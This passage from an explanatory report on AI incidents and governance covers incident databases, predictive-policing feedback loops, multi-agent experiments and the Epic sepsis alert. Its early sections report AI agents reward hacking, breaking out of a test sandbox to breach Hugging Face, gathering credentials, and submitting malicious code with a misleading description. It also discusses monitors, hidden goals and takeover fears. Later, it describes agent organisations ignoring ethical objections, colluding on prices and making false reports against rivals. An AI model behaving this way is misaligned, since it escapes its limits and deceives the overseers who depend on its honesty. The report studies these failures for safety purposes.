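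Wang and colleagues base their claim about settings on a comparison of reports about different systems, and did not run the same model under different settings. The agents with high autonomy are also mostly the more recent ones, so some of the differences may come from better models or from changes in what journalists cover. The researchers propose a more direct test that would keep the model and task fixed and change only the settings. OpenAI's repeat of ExploitGym is close to this design, and its result supports their claim.

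### Why incident databases cannot give rates

The databases do not record how many times people used the agents, so the table cannot be used to calculate failure rates or rank risks. Suppose people run one agent 10 million times a year and 20 of its failures reach a database, while they run another 100,000 times and five of its failures do. The first has four times as many entries, but its recorded rate is 2 failures per million runs, compared with 50 for the second. Uneven reporting would also distort the comparison. If journalists noticed only a tenth of the first agent's failures and all of the second's, the first agent's true rate would be 20 per million, while the second's would still be 50.

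*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of recorded agent incidents involving harm depends heavily on what people choose to publish. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a software company, collected 487 records of agent failures, attacks and vulnerabilities. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself took the action, and 24 per cent of these involved actual harm. The share rose to 40 per cent when they left out the ten websites that supplied the most records, because security researchers publish many weaknesses that they find before anyone is harmed. Among all 487 records, harm occurred in 87 of 92 failures without an attacker, but in only 2 of 199 responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities.

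Even the number of incidents depends on definitions. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened. They also ask whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. Kumar and colleagues would count an attack by 700 agents as one record.

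Public reports often lack the evidence needed to find a cause. Ezell and colleagues explain that databases rarely contain an agent's activity logs or recorded reasoning, which companies may consider sensitive. METR could correct the first account of the agents' motive only because it had these records. Other errors remain uncorrected. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children and found harm more often alongside misuse or failures of deployment or governance than alongside defects in a model. For the Baltimore County gun alert, they list the lack of a human confirmation step as a contributing cause, although the school district's security staff had checked the images and cancelled the alert. A reader of that entry might recommend adding a human check, which was the one safeguard that had worked.

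Incident databases are more reliable as evidence that a kind of failure exists, and developers can use them to find gaps in their tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a security test for agents in which all 1,054 cases involve an attacker. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for a failure like Replit's, in which nobody was trying to cause harm.

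### Do present failures predict what more capable systems will do?

Some researchers see the Hugging Face attack as a larger version of a failure they had long expected. Amodei and colleagues included reward hacking in their 2016 list, and OpenAI illustrates its report with an agent from about that time that circled a boat-racing course, collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The agents of 2026 did something similar with far greater abilities. OpenAI also found that some agents took bigger risks as they used more reasoning effort. Some began to collect credentials and access that had no direct use for their own task but might help the group. Theorists have predicted this too, because access and resources are useful for almost any goal. One of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, and perhaps the last, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

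This is a good reason to expect more failures of the same kind, since the cause, a capable agent under pressure to pass a test, will persist unless developers remove it. It is weaker evidence of how large those failures will be, because almost all the detail comes from one company's models in one unusual test, with safeguards turned down and tens of thousands of agents running at once.

Researchers who worry about a takeover fear a system that has acquired a goal its developers did not intend, behaves well while people are watching, and acts on the goal once they can no longer stop it. OpenAI's agents did not fit this description. Their goal was to pass a test, and they wrote their plans down where investigators could read them. In Greenblatt's example of the most severe deception of people, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. That is serious, but it does not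 show that the agent had a lasting hidden goal.

The incident does not show that such goals are absent either. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. In July, before its investigation began, it had argued that a full investigation should do so and trace misbehaviour back to training, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. A system that successfully hid such a goal would not appear in incident databases until it acted on it. Developers who fix visible misbehaviour carelessly could make hidden misbehaviour more likely. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

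The case for better engineering relies mostly on OpenAI's figures. Besides reporting the hundredfold reduction, the company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from investigating the breach. But monitors, narrower permissions and a rule for stopping broken tasks are ordinary measures, and most would also have helped in the Replit and PocketOS cases.

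Even a large reduction in how often agents try to break out may not be enough at this scale. Suppose 50,000 agents take a test and one in 50 tries to break out, which makes 1,000 attempts. Cutting that rate a hundredfold still leaves 10 attempts. If one of those succeeds, whether it can tell the other agents how matters more than the number of first attempts.

Großmann raises a more basic objection, citing proofs that no general procedure can certify that every sufficiently complex system will stay within its target. These are worst-case results, and he accepts that engineers can meet narrow objectives under restricted conditions. An engineer can deny an agent access to a production database without predicting everything the agent might do.

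Better engineering is therefore likely to prevent many failures like those of 2025 and 2026, if companies use it. OpenAI already had much of what it needed, just as Uber's car already had Volvo's brakes. Engineering is less likely to help against hidden goals, because monitors that read a model's reasoning help only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Limits on access do not depend on the model's honesty, but they can also fail. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July 2026, yet the agents got out through unknown weaknesses. Developers should therefore use several limits that do not share weaknesses, and assign someone to watch for the first one to fail.

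## Would well-aligned models be enough?

Monitoring and access limits are meant for systems that depart from their instructions, but harm can also arise when every model does what its designers specified. For example, software used to decide where police patrol learns from recorded crime, and police record more crime where they patrol more. The harm builds up through this feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data it later learns from.

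### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the loop using an urn, a container from which someone draws coloured balls at random. Suppose one patrol covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and their proportions represent the software's current estimate of where crime happens. Each day has three steps:

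1. The software draws a ball, and the patrol goes to the district of that colour.
2. The software puts the ball back.
3. If the officers discover a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

The assumptions are generous in that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, so nobody is prejudiced and no record is false. The aim is to match each district's share of patrols to its share of crime.

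Suppose a patrol has an 11 per cent chance of discovering a crime in A and a 10 per cent chance in B. District A should get 11 patrols in every 21, or 52.4 per cent. If the urn starts out even, about 52.4 per cent of the first new balls are red. But those balls increase A's share of patrols, and once 52.4 per cent of the urn is red, 54.8 per cent of the new balls are red. The same small difference in crime keeps adding to A's lead, and Ensign and colleagues proved that A's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 per cent.

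This drift can take a long time. On the urn's average path from one ball of each colour, A would reach two-thirds of the patrols after about 28,800 days, or 79 years. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software forgets old records. In a simulation based on two districts of Oakland, California, old balls disappeared at a rate of 1 per cent a round. The first district had 56.7 per cent of the estimated drug crime, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending it every patrol.

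If the two districts have equal crime rates, luck and old records determine how patrols are split between them. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a 40 per cent chance that one district will end up with more than 80 per cent of patrols. The longer the recorded history, the less luck matters. The police had recorded 609 incidents in one Oakland district and 379 in the other. An urn that started with those numbers would settle near 62 per cent for the first district, even if both had the same amount of crime.

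The repair discounts discoveries in heavily patrolled places. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10 per cent, but A gets 90 of every 100 patrols. Officers then discover nine crimes in A and one in B. If the software ignores 90 per cent of A's discoveries and 10 per cent of B's, it adds an average of 0.9 balls for each district, and the urn moves back towards an even split. To do this, the software draws a second ball after each discovery and adds a new one only if the two colours differ.

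Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because residents can report a crime whether or not police are patrolling nearby. The table shows the results of Ensign and colleagues' formulas for two pairs of crime rates.

| Data the software learns from | A's long-run share of patrols, rates of 11% and 10% | A's long-run share of patrols, rates of 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
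| Discoveries and residents' reports, weighted equally | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| Discoveries only, discounted by patrol frequency | 52.4% | 75% |
| Share of crime (the correct answer) | 52.4% | 75% |

With reports included, the error is small when the districts are similar. It is larger when they differ, which is when police have most reason to use such software. The calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is uneven in practice and that their correction might fail as a result.

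The evidence for these loops comes mostly from simulations. Lum and Isaac used Oakland's drug-crime records to simulate PredPol, a commercial program that police used in Los Angeles and other US cities. In their simulation, the program kept sending patrols back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues repeated the simulation but discounted the crimes that patrols discovered, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct split. Neither team followed real patrols.

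*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers used the program's predictions and days when they used human analysts' predictions. Two of the three researchers had co-founded the company behind PredPol. The trial did not test whether predictions drifted over the years, and it targeted burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves. The feedback loop should be strongest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover on their own, but its strength in real cities remains unknown.

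The software has a poor proxy, since it predicts recorded crime rather than crime. But the health-care model's label was wrong from the start, whereas these records are accurate wherever police look. They become misleading only as the software repeatedly acts on its own predictions, so a test on stored data could miss the problem. The repair changes which records the model receives, not the model itself.

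### Alignment of parts and wholes

Großmann uses the policing example to argue that a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. Even if a developer has shown that a model is aligned, someone must still show that a group of such models is aligned, and that the society using them is too. He therefore disagrees with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem. He thinks no single solution would make development safe.

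He describes two ways in which acceptable actions can add up to harm. In the first, a small group of hackers encounters unfamiliar software that would normally make them give up. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each answer is permissible, but together they make the attack feasible. In the second, AI makes a legitimate activity so easy that it overwhelms an institution. Anyone may send a public agency a comment or an application, but the agency relies on the time it takes to write one to keep the number manageable.

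Groups of agents can also go wrong, even when each agent does what its owner asked. Suppose two shops each tell an AI agent to maximise profit. Each agent learns to keep its price high for as long as the other does, so both owners get what they asked for and customers pay more. The example shows that individually aligned agents can produce a bad outcome together, but it depends on owners and customers disagreeing about what target the agents should pursue. Großmann's claim would be more surprising if it held for agents that all worked for the same client and had learned the same rules.

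### One agent or an organisation of agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of them work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models, which it trains to follow a published set of principles called a constitution. They gave the same task either to one agent or to an "AI organisation", a group of agents with different roles, all running on the same model.

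In ten of the 12 tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. One client, for instance, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, the agents worked as a software team:

- *News*: build a program that recommends 50 articles and attracts as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tend to get more views.
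- *Sepsis*: build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model graded each proposal for its business value and for how well it followed Claude's constitution. The researchers call the second grade an ethics score, but it mainly measures whether agents kept to their developer's rules. To evaluate the software, they ran it and counted the false stories it recommended and the sepsis cases it missed.

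With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better at business and worse on ethics. Single agents' proposals scored an average of 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more tasks, and refusals received full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from organisations, scored 74 proposals. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the automatic grader's.

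The agents' messages suggest how the gap arose. A manager split the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out the conflict. Like the operator in Uber's car, the reviewing agent was present but did not prevent the error.

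The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how the ethics score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a single Opus 4.1 agent.

| Task | Organisation, Opus 4.1 | Single agent, Opus 4.5 | Organisation, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| News | −0.14 | +0.21 | +0.07 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and organisations. In the news task, single agents and organisations improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of different sizes and structures, and found that size and structure had only small effects. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in an organisation. Organisations that ran on GPT-5 Mini were worse at business than single agents,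 partly because they failed to format their emails correctly.

The experiment suggests that a model's score when it works alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group, so a company that plans to use a group of agents should test the group. It does not establish that aligned agents form misaligned organisations, because nobody had shown that the single agents were aligned. Leaving out refusals, a single Opus 4.1 agent scored only 5.16 out of 7 when a client wanted to sell more painkillers. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The tasks were designed to set profit against ethics, so the results are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in ordinary work.

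### Rules and sanctions among agents

If a group of AI agents can behave worse than its members, developers may need to govern the group. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this while the agents are running, with public rules, monitoring, rewards and penalties. These are meant to make following the rules each agent's best option, whatever its goals.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper with the same main title. Two AI agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. In each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make. The more of a product the two firms made in total, the lower its price. The firms could keep prices up by each leaving one product to the other. To detect this, the researchers measured how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product,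 and compared the results with what they would expect from competing firms.

| Condition (90 simulated runs each) | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring, with warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, there was more collusion with the ban than without it. Fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 100 per cent for repeat offences, and agents could earn credits by returning to competition. Over the 90 runs, the monitoring system imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

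The fall in collusion is large, but the monitoring system based its fines partly on the same two quantities the researchers used to measure success. The agents may have learned to stay under the thresholds without giving customers much benefit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. The firms' profits fell by 16 per cent, but the fines account for some of the drop. A market with two firms is also much simpler than a real one.

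Agents can misuse enforcement against one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report rule-breakers and removed any agent that was reported. Half the agents ran on a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulated tasks. In simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbot services, these agents made false reports about their rivals, and the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In a simulated fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others harmed them too. Ye and Steinhardt got better results from rules that tracked each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more heavily.

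### How much does narrow alignment matter?

These experiments also show why narrow alignment, meaning getting a system to do what its developers or users want, is still worth pursuing. Much of the improvement in the consultancy and sepsis tasks came from using a newer model rather than a better organisation. Ye and Steinhardt's simple rule failed because half the agents were willing to abuse it. Großmann regards alignment as an important way to control risk, although he denies that it can be a complete solution.

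Whether narrow alignment is necessary depends on what a system can do. A bank can safely use an unreliable model to sort its post if a clerk checks every letter, but not an unreliable agent that moves money faster than anyone can check. As systems gain abilities and permissions, safety depends more on how they behave when nobody can correct them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to learn how to use them. They expect people to stay in control during a similar transition, partly because companies and regulators will demand evidence of reliability before they hand over important decisions. They also doubt that a developer can ensure safety by working on the model alone. A model that writes a persuasive email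 has no information about whether the user will send it to willing customers or to victims of fraud, so much of the protection has to come from email filters and other later defences.

This view fits the hospital, the benefits office and the police department, where the harm depended on how an institution used a prediction. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that no customer had adopted, so slow adoption gave no protection. Großmann accepts that people and institutions shape AI's effects, but adds that institutions also change in response to AI, which can create new risks.

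*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need taxpayers, workers and customers. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, people could lose influence without any system seizing power or disobeying its owner. For example, if a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike is a serious threat. If that share falls to 10 per cent because machines do most of the work, a strike threatens much less of the government's revenue, and the government has less reason to give way. This could happen even if each employer's decision to automate is sensible on its own. The losses of influence can also reinforce one another, since companies that need fewer workers can use their wealth to influence the law.

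The argument identifies a danger that tests of individual models would miss, but it is conceptual rather than empirical. People would still have votes and property, and systems aligned with them could help them defend both. States that depend on oil revenue are an imperfect comparison. Some neglect their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. The outcome may therefore depend on how strong institutions are before the change begins. The danger would look more serious if governments became less responsive to voters as revenue from taxes on wages fell.

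Another complaint is that alignment research draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored present ones, such as the exploitation of workers. Großmann similarly warns that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that society already needs.

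Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, those who read about AI as a threat to humanity did not become less concerned about present harms. The surveys measured public opinion, not government and foundation spending, so the complaint could still be right about research budgets. However, much of the work helps reduce both present harms and existential risk. For example, narrowing an agent's permissions protects today's databases and would also limit a more dangerous system.

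### Could a sociotechnical explanation be wrong?

After a failure, an investigator can nearly always find a rule, a manager or an incentive to blame. Critics can fairly object that "sociotechnical" explanations can therefore fit any failure and don't help predict one. The word "misalignment" has the same weakness when people decide what the system should have aimed for only after the harm. In both cases, investigators should say in advance what result would count against their explanation.

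If the arrangement around a model causes a harm, changing the arrangement while keeping the model should change the harm. If the harm stays the same, the arrangement did not cause it. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) uses this design, holding the task and the agents fixed and varying only the rule under which the agents operate. Shen and colleagues also varied the model, so their results could count against either an organisational explanation or one based on the model. In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the gap nearly disappeared with a newer model, so the organisation alone cannot have caused it. In the news task, the gap persisted when the model changed, which supports an organisational explanation.

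Police could run a similar test on a suspected feedback loop. Suppose the software sends 90 per cent of patrols to district A. For a few months, the department also sends a small number of patrols to districts chosen at random and records their results separately. If 500 of these random patrols in each district find 50 crimes in A and 48 in B, the districts are about equally risky, and the 90 per cent split probably comes from the software's own records. If they find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, the software's predictions about where crime occurs were right, and the sociotechnical explanation fails.

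Investigators cannot rerun an accident, but they can say which change would have prevented it and test that change in a simulation, as Volvo did for the crash in Tempe. An explanation that only lists the circumstances of the accident gives them no specific change to test.

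## How are the benefits and risks of a system weighed?

A hospital can end the false alarms from a diagnostic alert by switching it off, but it then loses the alert's correct warnings too. Even when a change would prevent a harm, as Volvo showed for the crash in Tempe, somebody has to compare what people gain and lose under each option to decide whether the change is worth making. Medical researchers have made such comparisons for decades, and a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals adopted serves as an example of how to make one for a machine learning system.

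### Origins in research ethics

In *The Belmont Report* (1979), a US national commission set out ethical principles for research on people. It asked researchers to gather systematic information about risks and benefits, including other ways of obtaining the same benefits. Researchers can use this information to check the design of their study, review committees to judge whether the risks are justified, and prospective participants to decide whether to take part.

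People affected by a machine learning system seldom get the chance to refuse it. A hospital that installs an alert as part of ordinary care usually doesn't ask patients whether its software may score them, and it may never submit the alert to a review committee. The deployer then has to weigh the benefits and risks on behalf of the people affected.

*The Belmont Report* cites the physiologist Claude Bernard's rule that researchers should not injure one person, however much others would benefit. But the report recognises that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which may expose people to risk. Its principles therefore allow some risk for the sake of benefits, though a large total benefit does not automatically justify seriously injuring a few people.

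### The steps of weighing

Weighing the benefits and risks of a machine learning system takes six steps. Suppose a hospital is considering an alert for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs prompt treatment.

1. *Name the decision and the comparator.* The decision is whether nurses on particular wards should receive an alert when a patient's score reaches a particular level. The comparator is what would happen without the alert, when doctors would still recognise many cases themselves. The hospital should also consider cheaper options, such as a checklist for nurses.
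2. *List who gains and who bears the harm.* Patients with sepsis gain if they get treatment sooner. Patients without it may receive needless tests and antibiotics, and others may wait while nurses respond to alerts. Managers may gain too, because US health agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates.
3. *Estimate likelihood, severity and reversibility.* A needless blood test is likely but mild, and the patient soon recovers from it. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal. Harm that nobody can undo calls for more caution than equally likely harm that staff can put right.
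4. *Measure benefits as strictly as harms.* A vendor's accuracy figure is not a benefit to patients. The hospital needs evidence of earlier treatment or fewer deaths than under the comparator, and it should check whether every group of patients shares in the gain.
5. *Choose between deploying, changing, piloting and refusing.* The hospital could deploy the alert, change who receives it, try it on two wards or decide against it. A pilot makes sense if its results could change the decision.
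6. *Monitor the system, with a stated stopping rule.* Before launch, the hospital writes down which results would make it switch the alert off and who has the authority to do so, as the alderman had in Amsterdam.

Several organisations have turned this kind of work into questionnaires. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US group that campaigns against housing discrimination, published one in 2026 for organisations that use AI in housing, lending and insurance. The Alliance first reviewed existing assessments, including an international standard and tools from Canada and Ontario. Its paper, *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits*, says these assessments tend to focus on identifying risks, pay little attention to benefits and often stop at launch. Many call for general descriptions of fairness instead of measurements, and leave out the people affected.

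The Alliance's own assessment has 60 questions in eight steps. Assessors examine the model and its stakeholders, then the effects of the data, the algorithm and its output. The last steps cover fairness measures, opportunities for consumers, and the law. *NFHA's AI Risk/Benefit Evaluation Framework*, the tool's own page, gives the number of questions as 61 and describes a scoring system in which the answers add up to between 33 and 100.

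A questionnaire like this can make a lender collect evidence that it would otherwise overlook. However, its single score needs careful interpretation, because a well-documented lending model that seriously harms rejected applicants could get the same total as a poorly documented one that does little harm. The order of the questions also matters, because an organisation that begins by assessing a model can fall into the solutionism trap.

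### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems supplies electronic patient record software to many US hospitals. The software has a model that predicts sepsis from about 50 variables, including laboratory results, vital signs and medication orders, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when University of Michigan researchers independently tested it on their own hospital's records.

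*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7 per cent. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted an alert if the score reached 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. The following table is based on their totals.

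| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 83 per cent of patients without sepsis (its specificity). Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of these patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

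The model's C index, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but he thought its definition of sepsis was of little use to hospitals or patients.

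### How many false alarms is one detection worth?

Sensitivity and specificity cannot tell a hospital whether to use the alert, because they do not show how bad a missed case is compared with a needless check. Statisticians combine the two in a measure called net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of a method called decision curve analysis:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n)/k

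Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number of correct detections (true positives) and FP is the number of false alarms (false positives). k is the number of false alarms that cancel out the value of one detection.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the calculation with a wine importer's profit. The importer earns dollars and spends euros, so has to convert one into the other before subtracting. In the same way, k converts false alarms into detections. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cases among 100 patients with no false alarms.

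Doctors can work out k from the lowest risk at which they would act. If that risk is p, k is (1 − p)/p. In the guide's main example, a doctor would do up to ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer, and so recommends a biopsy when a patient's risk is above 10 per cent. At that threshold, nine of every ten biopsies are unnecessary, so k is 9.

The guide also advises comparing any model with the simple alternatives of acting on nobody and acting on everybody. For sepsis, acting on everybody means staff would check every patient, whatever the score. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 hospitalisations, calculated by applying the formula to the Michigan figures.

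| Value of k | No alert | Epic alert | Alert on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −9.9 | −120.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 | −27.0 |
| 15 | 0 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 14.0 | 19.7 |

A hospital should prefer the Epic alert to both no alert and alerting on everyone only if it thinks one detection is worth k false alarms, with k between about 7 and 17. The Epic alert produced 6,128 false alarms for 843 detections, or 7.3 for each, so it is better than no alert only if k is above 7.3. Alerting on everyone would add 1,709 detections and 29,775 false alarms, or 17.4 for each extra detection, so it is better than the Epic alert if k is above 17.4.

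The number of false alarms that one detection is worth, k, depends on what staff do when an alert arrives. If a nurse spends two minutes looking at the patient, k could easily be 50, and the hospital would do better to check every patient than to use the model. If every alert leads to a course of strong antibiotics, k might be as low as 5, and the hospital would do better with no alerts at all. A hospital can therefore change whether a model is worth using by changing how staff respond to its alerts.

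The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but the thirtieth of a shift may do more damage than the first if nurses have begun to ignore alerts. It adds up gains and losses across all patients, so it does not show whether one group gets most of the false alarms. Choosing k is a value judgement, and patients may reasonably disagree with the people who make it. Vickers and colleagues suggest agreeing on a range of reasonable values of k and checking whether the same option is best throughout. Here the best option changes twice between 5 and 20, so a hospital still has to discuss how much harm its false alarms do.

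### What would doctors have done anyway?

The calculation counts all 843 detections as benefits of the alert, but doctors had already noticed most of those patients. Wong and colleagues found that only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, describes these 183 as 7 per cent of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, but they are 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis.

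If those 183 alerts were the only ones that could have helped, each useful alert came with about 37 others, roughly 33 for patients without sepsis and four for patients whom doctors were already treating in time. If every unhelpful alert does the same harm, the system is better than no alert only if the benefit of one useful alert outweighs the harm of 37 unhelpful ones. Doctors may accept more false alarms to find a patient whom they would otherwise have treated late, so the right value of k is higher here than in the first calculation. But the alert could have helped at most 183 patients, and only if it arrived early enough and staff acted on it.

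Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards should use a higher one. It also claimed the 183 patients as a success, because the model "would likely have identified" people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

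Epic was right that a hospital should choose its threshold to suit the staff who will respond. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the alert already missed 67 per cent of cases and would then have missed more. Changing the threshold cannot make the model better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, and the C index of 0.63 measures that ability across all thresholds. The claim about the 183 patients covers the benefit but not the other 6,788 alerts.

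A later Michigan study suggests why the model added so little. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Clinicians order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already think a patient may be ill, so a model that uses these records can score well by detecting what they already suspect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87 per cent to 63 per cent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only data from before a blood culture was ordered. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 per cent of the alerts in 2023.

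Still, an inaccurate alert can help if it prompts staff to act sooner. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients at one hospital. Staff saw the alerts for 285 patients, who got antibiotics sooner than the 313 whose alerts the hospital silenced. Random assignment makes this better evidence of an effect than any accuracy figure, although faster antibiotics do not by themselves show that more patients survived.

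A study of 226 emergency patients reached the opposite conclusion, according to Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022). Patients who scored 6 or more got antibiotics 136 minutes after triage, compared with 186 minutes for the rest. But those patients may have looked sicker to their doctors, who would then have treated them sooner even without an alert.

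### Is the second version better?

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It did better than the original on every measure and at every site. Its C index ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to what Epic had reported.

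The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. From their results, we can calculate the values of k for which the new alert is better than both no alert and alerting on everyone.

| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Approximate range of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 7 to 49 |
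| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 3 to 32 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 3 to 65 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4 to 130 |

These ranges are much wider than the first version's 7 to 17, so many more hospitals could reasonably choose the new alert. Each hospital still has to test it, because a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its staff would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 caught. The C index cannot reveal this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the C index unchanged, but a patient whose real risk is 40 per cent would hear that it was 4 per cent and might refuse a biopsy.

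The results probably overstate how well the alert performs. The model cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. The researchers also identified suspected infections from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted those orders, it could have contributed to the diagnosis it was credited with predicting. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests this effect was small.

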